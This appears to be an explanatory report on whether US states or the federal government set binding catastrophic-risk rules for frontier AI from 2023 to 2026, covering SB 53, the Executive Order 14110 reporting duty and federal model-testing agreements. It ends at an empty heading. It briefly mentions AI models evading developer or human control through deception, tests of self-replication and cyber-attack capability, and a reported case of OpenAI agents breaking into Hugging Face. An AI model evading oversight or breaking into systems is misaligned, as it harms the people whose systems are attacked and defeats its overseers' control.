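# States versus Washington as the source of catastrophic-risk rules for frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

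## What makes an AI rule binding, and who in America can make one

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train at great expense. Since 2023, presidents, federal agencies, members of Congress and state legislators have all announced measures meant to keep these models from causing mass death or enormous damage. Some of these measures placed legal duties on the companies, others were voluntary, and several were drafts that never became law. This section identifies which ones developers were legally required to follow.

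### The basic terms

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, legally defines much of the vocabulary. Its full text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Such a cutoff is called a compute threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can cross the threshold by continuing to train a model that started below it. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or who has begun training one and intends to use that much computation. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

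President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) used the same threshold of 10^26 operations for models, and also covered any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of exactly that size would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum speed, and longer in practice. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two Anthropic models from 2024, took roughly 1.6 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25 operations respectively. Both figures are below the American threshold and above the European Union's, which is 10^25.

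Legislators set thresholds by training computation because it is a fair proxy for what a model can do, and because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But a fixed threshold covers more and more models as training runs grow, unless someone raises it, as Epoch AI points out in its forecast of model counts. California's legislature anticipated this and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

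Catastrophic risk is narrower than the phrase suggests. Under SB 53 it means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
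- It carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition would not cover a chatbot that gave bad medical advice to a million people, one at a time, no matter how many of them it harmed.

### Five questions to ask of a rule

An obligation is binding when a developer cannot decline it, because legal authority stands behind it and a sanction follows a breach. Five questions bring this out:

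1. Whom does the rule bind? Many federal directives on AI bind only federal officials.
2. What legal authority does it rest on?
3. What sanction follows a breach?
4. Who enforces it?
5. How easily can someone undo it?

Voluntary agreements fail on the third question. Leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, for example, but a signatory that walked away would owe no fine. Voluntary commitments can, however, become legal duties. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that the major developers were already voluntarily publishing safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The act then made publication compulsory for large developers and allowed the state to sue them for penalties if they broke their own frameworks.

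### Who can make one

An executive order is an instruction from the President, usually to federal officials. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a guide written for Congress, that an order has legal effect only if it draws on the President's constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. Any duty or penalty it imposes on a company therefore depends on some other source of law. Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industry and national defense, to have the Secretary of Commerce require reports from developers. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has a section that directs agencies to design a voluntary framework and states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing. Of the two, only Biden's order could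 lead to duties on developers. Orders are also the easiest of these instruments to undo. Trump revoked Biden's on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after its signing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

Federal agencies can bind companies directly if Congress has given them the power. To make a general rule, an agency must normally publish a proposal and take comments under the Administrative Procedure Act, and a court can set the rule aside if the agency skips the steps or oversteps the statute. The statute sets the penalties, and the agency usually enforces the rule. Repealing a rule ordinarily requires the same procedure, so a rule tends to be harder to undo than an order. An agency can sometimes act on a single company without following this procedure. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic what export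 lawyers call an "is-informed letter." According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a license before the company could export its Mythos and Fable models or give any foreign person access to them. Few federal measures are harder to refuse, although Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported doubts about whether export law reaches that far. The department withdrew the letter eighteen days later, according to dates in Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation.

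A federal statute would score best on almost every question. Congress can bind developers in all fifty states, choose the penalty and name the enforcer, and only another act of Congress or a court ruling can remove the duty. Congress has passed no such statute for frontier models, though it has produced drafts that differ a good deal in strength. A House draft of June 2026 would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to go further, with a legal duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to stop the release of unsafe models.

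States have their own lawmaking power, so they need no permission from Washington to legislate. A state's legislature can repeal its law, a court can strike it down, and Congress can displace it, but a President cannot repeal it by order. California's SB 53 carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. Illinois's 2026 act follows the same pattern, with up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. For a company just over California's revenue threshold, one maximum fine would be about 0.2 percent of annual revenue, so the deterrent depends heavily on how many violations a court finds. SB 53 also requires smaller frontier developers to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, but its penalty section names only large developers. The five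 questions can have different answers for two duties in the same statute.

A state attorney general can also sue under general law, which was not written with AI in mind. California sued OpenAI this way in November 2026. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about interference with rights that a community shares. Each defendant faces a small penalty of $2,500 per violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), plus restitution and the surrender of profits. A court order would matter more, because a judge who agreed with the state could tell OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which may be a heavier demand than anything in SB 53. The order would bind only the defendants,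 and only if the state wins or the company settles. Until then the company faces allegations, and a dismissal or a successful appeal would end the matter. SB 53 allows such suits because its duties add to those under existing law.

### Floors and ceilings

Under preemption, federal law displaces state law. Congress can set a floor, which is a national minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which bars states from requiring more than federal law does. A ceiling can come with weak federal duties or none, which is why so much of the argument in Washington has been about what states would get in exchange.

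The House draft paired its federal duties with a three-year ban on states writing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models." The Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Trump's order of December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), threatened state laws less directly, because an order cannot repeal a state statute. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones.

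SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, though federal law would prevail even without that clause. The act defers further to federal rules by letting California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal incident-reporting standard at least as strict as the state's. A developer that meets the federal standard then satisfies the state one. SB 53 in turn overrides city and county rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risks, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois has reserved AI regulation to the state.

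### What "main venue" could mean

A venue is a body that makes or enforces rules, such as the White House, an agency, Congress, a state legislature, a court, or the EU. Calling the states the "main" venue for catastrophic-risk rules could mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

The claim that states are the source of these rules could mean that they have written most of the duties. Within the United States this is the easiest version to defend, because California, New York and Illinois have frontier statutes and Congress has none. The claim could also mean that states have written the strictest duties, which is harder to defend. Illinois requires an annual independent audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a step beyond California and New York, but CSIS finds that the EU's rules cover more models and more kinds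 of harm than any state law. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, while it was in effect, also restricted who could use a model at all. Finally, the claim could be about where officials enforce duties against actual companies. A state may have statutes and never bring a case, or it may sue under older laws written for other purposes, as California did in its suit against OpenAI.

If the states became the main venue for these rules, they may have done so by default, because others failed to act, or by design, because someone chose them. For example, advocates may have taken their bills to state capitals, or legislators in Sacramento or Albany may have meant to set national policy.

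Lawyers and analysts often write as though states obviously became the source of these rules by default. CSIS describes states legislating "in the absence of a federal AI framework," and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) observes that three states have built what is essentially a national framework without federal action. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither rules out a deliberate choice, because someone may have picked the states precisely because Congress was stuck. The Illinois statute closely tracks those of California and New York, which shows that legislators copied a template once one existed but is little evidence of why the first of them started. Better evidence would be the order of events and the reasons people gave at the time for going to one body and not another.

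### Timeline, October 2023 to December 2026

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- May 2024: Leading AI companies sign the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments.
- June 2024: The European Union enacts its AI Act.
- August 2024: The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) signs testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047.
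- 20 January 2025: President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110.
- June 2025: AISI becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- June 2025: New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act.
- July 2025: The US Senate drops a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
- July 2025: The White House releases America's AI Action Plan.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- 25 November 2025: In a letter that the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) announces, 36 attorneys general oppose preemption in the annual defense bill.
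- 11 December 2025: Trump signs an order aimed at state AI laws.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- March 2026: The White House publishes recommendations for a federal AI law.
- April 2026: Anthropic restricts the release of its Mythos model.
- By June 2026: CAISI adds testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
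- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- 4 June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan release the House draft, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department issues its export-control directive to Anthropic.
- 30 June 2026: The Commerce Department withdraws the directive.
- 6 July 2026: Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signs SB 315.
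- 21 July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face.
- 14 September 2026: Press reports describe the Senate draft.
- 30 September 2026: California's Attorney General serves OpenAI with an investigative subpoena.
- 16 November 2026: California sues OpenAI.
- December 2026: Congress has still enacted no frontier AI statute.

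## The federal reporting duty under Executive Order 14110

From January 2024 to January 2025, companies training the largest AI models in the United States were legally required to report them to the Commerce Department. This was the only general federal duty on frontier developers between 2023 and 2026. The export-control letter of June 2026 was also compulsory, but it went to one company. Congress never voted for the reporting duty, which President Biden created by executive order under a Korean War statute that lets the government survey industry.

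### The power to survey industry

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President steer private companies toward the needs of national defense. Title I lets him prioritize some contracts over others, Title III lets him subsidize production, and Title VII contains various supporting powers. Section 705, in Title VII, authorizes him to demand information, reports and records from any person, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise," as needed to administer the Act. In 2003 Congress amended the section to confirm that this power extends to studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

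Presidents have delegated the power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses it. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 memo from the legal research group LawAI, says BIS usually uses the power to produce an "industrial base assessment," a survey of one defense-related industry at one point in time. BIS had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

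Companies must answer, and anyone who willfully fails to comply with section 705 faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A court can also enforce a subpoena and punish further refusal as contempt. Officials must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it begins and make sure no federal agency already has adequate data. They may not publish confidential answers unless the President determines that withholding them would harm the national defense.

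This power appealed to the White House largely because it already existed. When Commerce proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024, Insurance Journal (2024) noted that AI legislation had stalled in Congress. In a memo, LawAI likewise expected that major legislation might be years away and that the government would have to use existing laws. The memo concluded that those laws could not support a full licensing system for frontier models, but it listed the Defense Production Act among the most promising for tracking them. Section 705 of the Act is a power to collect information, so Biden could use it to require companies to report on their models but not to impose broader obligations.

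### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. It covered companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" what it called dual-use foundation models. These are general-purpose models, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order's examples were:

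- helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- automating powerful cyberattacks;
- evading human control through deception.

A developer could not escape the definition by adding safeguards that stopped users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

Companies had to keep the government informed of any training under way or planned, and of how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They had to report who owned and held each model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) and how they secured them. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without its owner's permission. Companies also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, and describe what they had done in response.

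The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

The word "any" in Section 4.2 meant that companies had to disclose the tests they had run but did not have to run tests, so a developer that had never checked whether its model could help make a biological weapon had no result to send. A developer with an alarming result had to report it but could still release the model, because the section set no safety standard and gave no official the power to delay a release. Insurance Journal described the order as requiring test results before models reached the public, but the text requires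 reports "on an ongoing basis" and sets no such deadline. Officials would get early warning mainly from the duty to disclose planned training.

Under a separate and simpler duty, any company, individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, even if the owner never trained a model. Another part of section 4.2 directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models. Biden based that part on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

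### Where the thresholds fell

The Commerce Department was to apply the order's computing thresholds until it wrote its own. The order set them at 10^26 operations for most models, 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, and 10^20 operations per second for clusters.

The cluster threshold covered machines that could train a reportable general model within about a month. A cluster at the threshold would need about 11.6 days at its theoretical maximum speed, or about 29 days at a more realistic 40 percent of that speed. A cluster a tenth as large would have been exempt. It could still have trained such a model in about 289 days at 40 percent of its maximum speed, but the developer would have had to report the model itself.

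The cluster threshold was a poor fit for biological models. A cluster at the threshold, running at 40 percent of capacity, could perform 10^23 operations in about 42 minutes, and one a thousandth as powerful could do so in 29 days. The cluster reports would therefore have missed most of the computers capable of training a reportable biological model, and the government would have had to learn of such models from their developers.

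### What companies reported in 2024

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at Stanford University the same day that the survey would make companies "share with us every time they train a new large language model," according to an article carried by the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. Her description was much broader than the order, whose threshold excluded nearly every model then in existence. On 29 January the White House announced in a fact sheet, kept by the American Presidency Project, that agencies had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report.

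At least some companies answered the survey. BIS's notice of its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) refers to companies that had completed it and to information the agency had collected through it. No company's answers appear to be public. LawAI found in July 2024 that Commerce had published no details of the requirements beyond its first announcements, and section 705's confidentiality rule discourages publication. MuckRock's *AI disclosures*, a public-records request, sought everything that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and others had sent under section 4.2.

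Most of what companies had to report to the government in 2024 probably concerned future training, security and computing clusters rather than finished models above the threshold. BIS estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that the 10^26 figure was higher than the computation used to train "all or virtually all models in use." Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the leading models of that year, was trained with only about a third of that amount.

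### The rule that Commerce proposed

The January survey was a single request, although the order called for continuing reports. On 11 September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to supply them. A company would have had to notify BIS if it planned, within the next six months, to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or to acquire a large cluster. The process would have worked as follows:

1. The company emails its notification by the next quarterly date: 15 April, 15 July, 15 October or 15 January.
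2. BIS replies with detailed questions, and the company has 30 days to answer them.
3. If a notification or an answer is incomplete, the company has 14 days to resubmit it.
4. If BIS asks for clarification, the company has seven days to provide it.
5. If the company has nothing further to report, it confirms this every quarter for seven quarters, after which it can stop.

A company planning a training run for September would have had to disclose it by 15 April. Officials could then have had detailed answers about the company's security before the run started. The January survey could ensure this only for runs that companies were planning at the time.

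BIS would have asked about the three subjects listed in the order, which were training, weights and red-team results. It added a fourth, covering other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about activities and risks that raised national security concerns. BIS presented this fourth subject in its notice as a requirement of the order, but the order lists only three. The addition would have let BIS ask about almost any danger it came to worry about, including ones nobody had thought of in 2023.

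The proposal also changed the thresholds:

| | Executive Order 14110 | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Biological-sequence models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second, in a single data center, with network links above 100 gigabits per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, with network links above 300 gigabits per second and no single-site condition |

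The rule dropped the order's single-site condition, so it could have covered a cluster spread over several buildings if the links between them were fast enough. But it also required faster links than the order did, which would have excluded some clusters that the order covered.

BIS expected companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the new reports. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time, which was unlikely to cripple a company able to train a frontier model. But the information was sensitive, and BIS invited comments on how to collect and store it.

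Comments closed on 11 October 2024, and Commerce never made the rule final. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), based on a copy made that November, lists it as not finalized. FR Tracker, a site that follows federal rules, still showed only the proposal in February 2026. There is no sign of a formal withdrawal, and the proposal seems to have stalled once the order behind it was revoked. Because a proposed rule isn't binding, companies never had to file the quarterly reports.

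### The revocation and the replacement order

President Trump revoked the order on the day he took office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it 59th among 78 revoked measures. The opening section criticizes diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism," but does not mention AI. Trump had promised during the campaign to repeal Biden's AI order, but this document gives no specific reason for ending the reports.

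The revocation ended Commerce's instruction to collect reports, and with it developers' continuing duty to file them. It also directed two White House officials to review all agency actions taken under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. It did not change the Defense Production Act and expressly preserved agencies' legal powers, so Commerce could in principle have sent AI developers another survey immediately. The department's AI Safety Institute also remained in place, although its testing agreements with developers were voluntary.

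Three days later Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, titled *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It made American dominance in AI official policy, called for an action plan, and told officials to look for measures taken under Biden's order that obstructed that policy. It placed no reporting duty on developers. The Congressional Research Service notes that Trump's 2026 order on frontier models shares some tasks with Biden's. Its oversight of developers, however, is voluntary. California's legislators used the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and again in SB 53 after the federal duty had ended.

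### Did the Act reach AI safety?

Whether another President could revive the duty depends on a legal question that no court settled. The fullest case against Biden's use of the Act is *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. Section 705 covers information needed to enforce or administer the Act, so a demand for information must serve one of the Act's purposes. Mehra considers the central purpose to be keeping critical goods and services available for national defense. Presidents have used the Act to obtain weapons materials, fuel, vaccines and masks, but AI was not in short supply. Mehra argues that the government wanted the reports mainly to prepare future regulation, and that the Act does not authorize it to gather information for that purpose.

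Mehra also suggests two grounds on which a court might have ruled against the order. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court required a clear connection between an executive order and the purposes of the statute behind it. And under the major questions doctrine, judges hesitate to find a power of great economic or political importance in a statute that does not clearly grant it.

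BIS anticipated much of this in its notice. The agency argued that makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI and will need the most capable models to stay competitive with foreign rivals. The government therefore has to know which companies are building such models, whether the models are reliable enough for uses in which an accident could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. The defense industry must also prepare for adversaries who use the same models to develop weapons. On this reasoning, a red-team result about biological weapons is information about the country's defenses. Alan Estevez, who headed BIS, said in its announcement that the rule would build on the agency's "long history" of defense industry surveys.

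The agency's argument is strongest on reliability and security, which any military buyer would ask about. It is weaker for tests of whether a model can copy itself, though the Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. LawAI regarded critics' objections as of mid-2024 as legally dubious. One was that the Act concerns production, not restriction, but a duty to report restricts very little. Another was that AI is not a national emergency, but section 705 does not require one.

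Mehra's brief is weaker than it first appears, because Mehra attributes aims to section 4.2 that come from elsewhere in the order. The quoted passages about fraud, discrimination and the labeling of AI content are from the order's opening sections. Section 4.2 itself refers to national defense and critical infrastructure, and the tests it names concern weapons, hacking, influence and self-replication. Mehra also accepts that courts would probably defer to a President who made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Some of section 4.2's requirements were already close to that, and a redrafted order could have come closer.

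The more serious difficulty is the reporting's duration. LawAI, which defended the order, observed that earlier surveys collected information at a single point in time, while this one was to continue indefinitely. It also noted that President George H. W. Bush had objected in 1992 to using section 705 for industrial surveys in peacetime, calling it an inappropriate intrusion on business owners. His objection has no legal force, but a judge might well have asked when an indefinite survey becomes a regulation, and the quarterly rule would have made that question hard to avoid.

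LawAI knew of no lawsuit by July 2024, and Mehra was still discussing judicial review as a hypothetical in January 2025. The argument returned in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was threatening to use the Act against Anthropic. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, said that Biden's precedent made it harder for the company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. The article added that Hegseth probably had Title I in mind, a far stronger power, and that one lawful use of the Act does not make every demand under it lawful. In May, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argued that Title VII was a poor basis for governing frontier models. It mainly criticized compulsory government vetting of models before release, a much larger demand than a report.

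### How binding the duty was

The order bound only the Secretary of Commerce. Companies came under a duty when BIS used section 705 to send them the survey, which they could not lawfully decline to answer. Despite the doubts about its legal basis, the duty therefore differed from the voluntary commitments of the same years.

The $10,000 fine was too small to matter to a frontier developer, and is a hundredth of the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A possible year in prison would have mattered more to an executive deciding whether to withhold a test result, but prosecutors would have had to prove that the failure was willful. Commerce collected the answers and the Attorney General controlled any litigation, so enforcement depended entirely on the administration in office. No state or private party could have enforced the duty if the administration chose not to.

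The duty was weakest on the last of the five questions, how easily someone could undo it. Less than a year after BIS sent its survey, a single line in a list of revoked orders ended the reporting. A final rule would have been harder to undo, but BIS took more than ten months after the order to publish a proposal, which left about four months to finish before the revocation. Even if BIS had finished in time, the Congressional Review Act would have let the new Congress cancel such a recent rule by simple majority with the President's signature.

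## Testing agreements with the federal AI institute

After the reporting duty lapsed in January 2025, federal officials still had one regular way to examine frontier models before public release. A small office in the Commerce Department tests them under voluntary agreements with developers. The office has had three names since Biden's 2023 order. By May 2026, five of the largest American developers had signed agreements with it.

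### What a testing agreement has to settle

A testing agreement has to settle who hands over a model, what the testers receive and when, what they may say afterward, and what happens if the developer refuses access or ignores a finding. Because a developer can walk away without penalty, much of an agreement's force depends on what the testers may say. Testers who report only to the developer depend on its goodwill, because they can't embarrass it by publishing what they find.

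In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House to test their models before release, partly with outside experts. They named no federal tester because the government did not yet have one, and they did not promise to withhold a model that tested badly. Leading companies later agreed to share details with a new division of the Commerce Department and to follow the administration's guidelines on testing, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News.

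### The first agreements and tests

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the Commerce Department had set up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each agreement would give the institute access to the company's major new models before and after public release, and the two sides would study how to measure and reduce risks. The announcement did not define a "major" model, specify how long the testers would have, or mention any consequence for a company that stopped cooperating.

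The institute published the results of two tests in late 2024, both run jointly with its British counterpart, UK AISI. The first covered an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes testing done before release, but the technical report came out on 19 November, four weeks after the model. The American testers measured how often the model succeeded at hacking tasks, how well it could write software and develop AI, and whether its safeguards held. They used a language model to grade the answers in the safeguard tests (US AISI 2024).

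The second test, in December, covered OpenAI's o1. US AISI and UK AISI ran separate sets of tests on hacking, biology, and software and AI development, and gave OpenAI the findings before the release. They compared o1 with two other OpenAI models and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and cautioned that the comparison measured only relative improvement. A test like this can show that a new model hacks better than the last one, but not how much hacking ability is too much, so no result could have established that OpenAI should hold o1 back.

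### From AISI to CAISI

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. At an awards ceremony the week before, he had said that people want somewhere to go to ask whether a model is safe, but "we're not going to regulate it," according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

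The center kept its voluntary agreements and its tests for national security risks, but its priorities changed. Its mission page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, directs it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. The center also looks for backdoors and malign influence in foreign models and represents the United States in opposing other governments' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

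In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie presented the change as a continuation of the core mission under a new name. That was largely true of the technical work. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 analysis, found that the center had kept testing frontier models throughout. The center's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI.

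The center's leadership has been far less stable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and in November ABC News reported that the head of NIST was also serving as acting director. By then the center had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which includes "Super Intelligence," President Trump's preferred term for AI.

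The center also has a small budget. ABC News puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan, which brings the 2026 figure to about $15 million, and estimates that UK AISI has almost six times as much. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

### What the center has published

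Since the renaming, CAISI's published evaluations have focused on Chinese models, with American models included for comparison. NIST's list of the center's publications, which runs to December 2026, includes no evaluation devoted to an American frontier model since the joint tests of 2024.

In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model (anyone can download its weights) from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. CAISI compared it with six other models on eight benchmarks, five of which appear here. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

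| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known software flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 93.1 | 86.2 |

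Kimi K2 Thinking trailed the leading American models at hacking and software, though it scored highest of all seven models on one mathematics test. CAISI also found that its answers matched the Chinese Communist Party's talking points about 26 percent of the time in Chinese and 7 percent in English.

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July, CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from December 2025. At hacking, it matched an Anthropic model from February 2026, a gap of only about four months. Its safeguards also failed to stop it from helping develop working cyberattacks. Stronger safeguards would have had limited effect,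 because anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get around them.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is the report most relevant to catastrophic risk. In one test, the testers gave the model each of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measured how far it got toward a complete attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, but it never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

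In the other test, Kimi K3 had to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself once someone gave it initial access. Real networks may be harder to attack, since the simulated one had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attack.

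The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The public therefore also learned about American models from a report on a Chinese one. The two most reliable closed models completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two 2024 agreements to reflect Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson confirmed to Axios that the work with Anthropic and OpenAI was continuing under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

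NIST gives more detail about these agreements than it did about the first two. The center can evaluate models before and after release, and developers "frequently" supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. These versions are useful because a model's refusal to write malware is little evidence of whether it could, and a thief who stole its weights might be able to remove the refusals. Experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, presumably so that evaluators can use secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. However, the June 2026 order on frontier models assigned other agencies to build a classified cyber benchmark.

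By May the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of models that developers had not yet released. Only a handful of the evaluations have public reports.

Companies may also want different things from an agreement. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* focuses mostly on joint research into testing methods and compares the work to stress-testing airbags and brakes. That comparison makes the agreements sound stronger than they are. Federal car-safety officials share their crash data with the public and prescribe national standards, as ABC News notes, while CAISI sets no standard that a model must pass. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements and gave no explanation, Transformer reported.

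### The instruction to stop publishing

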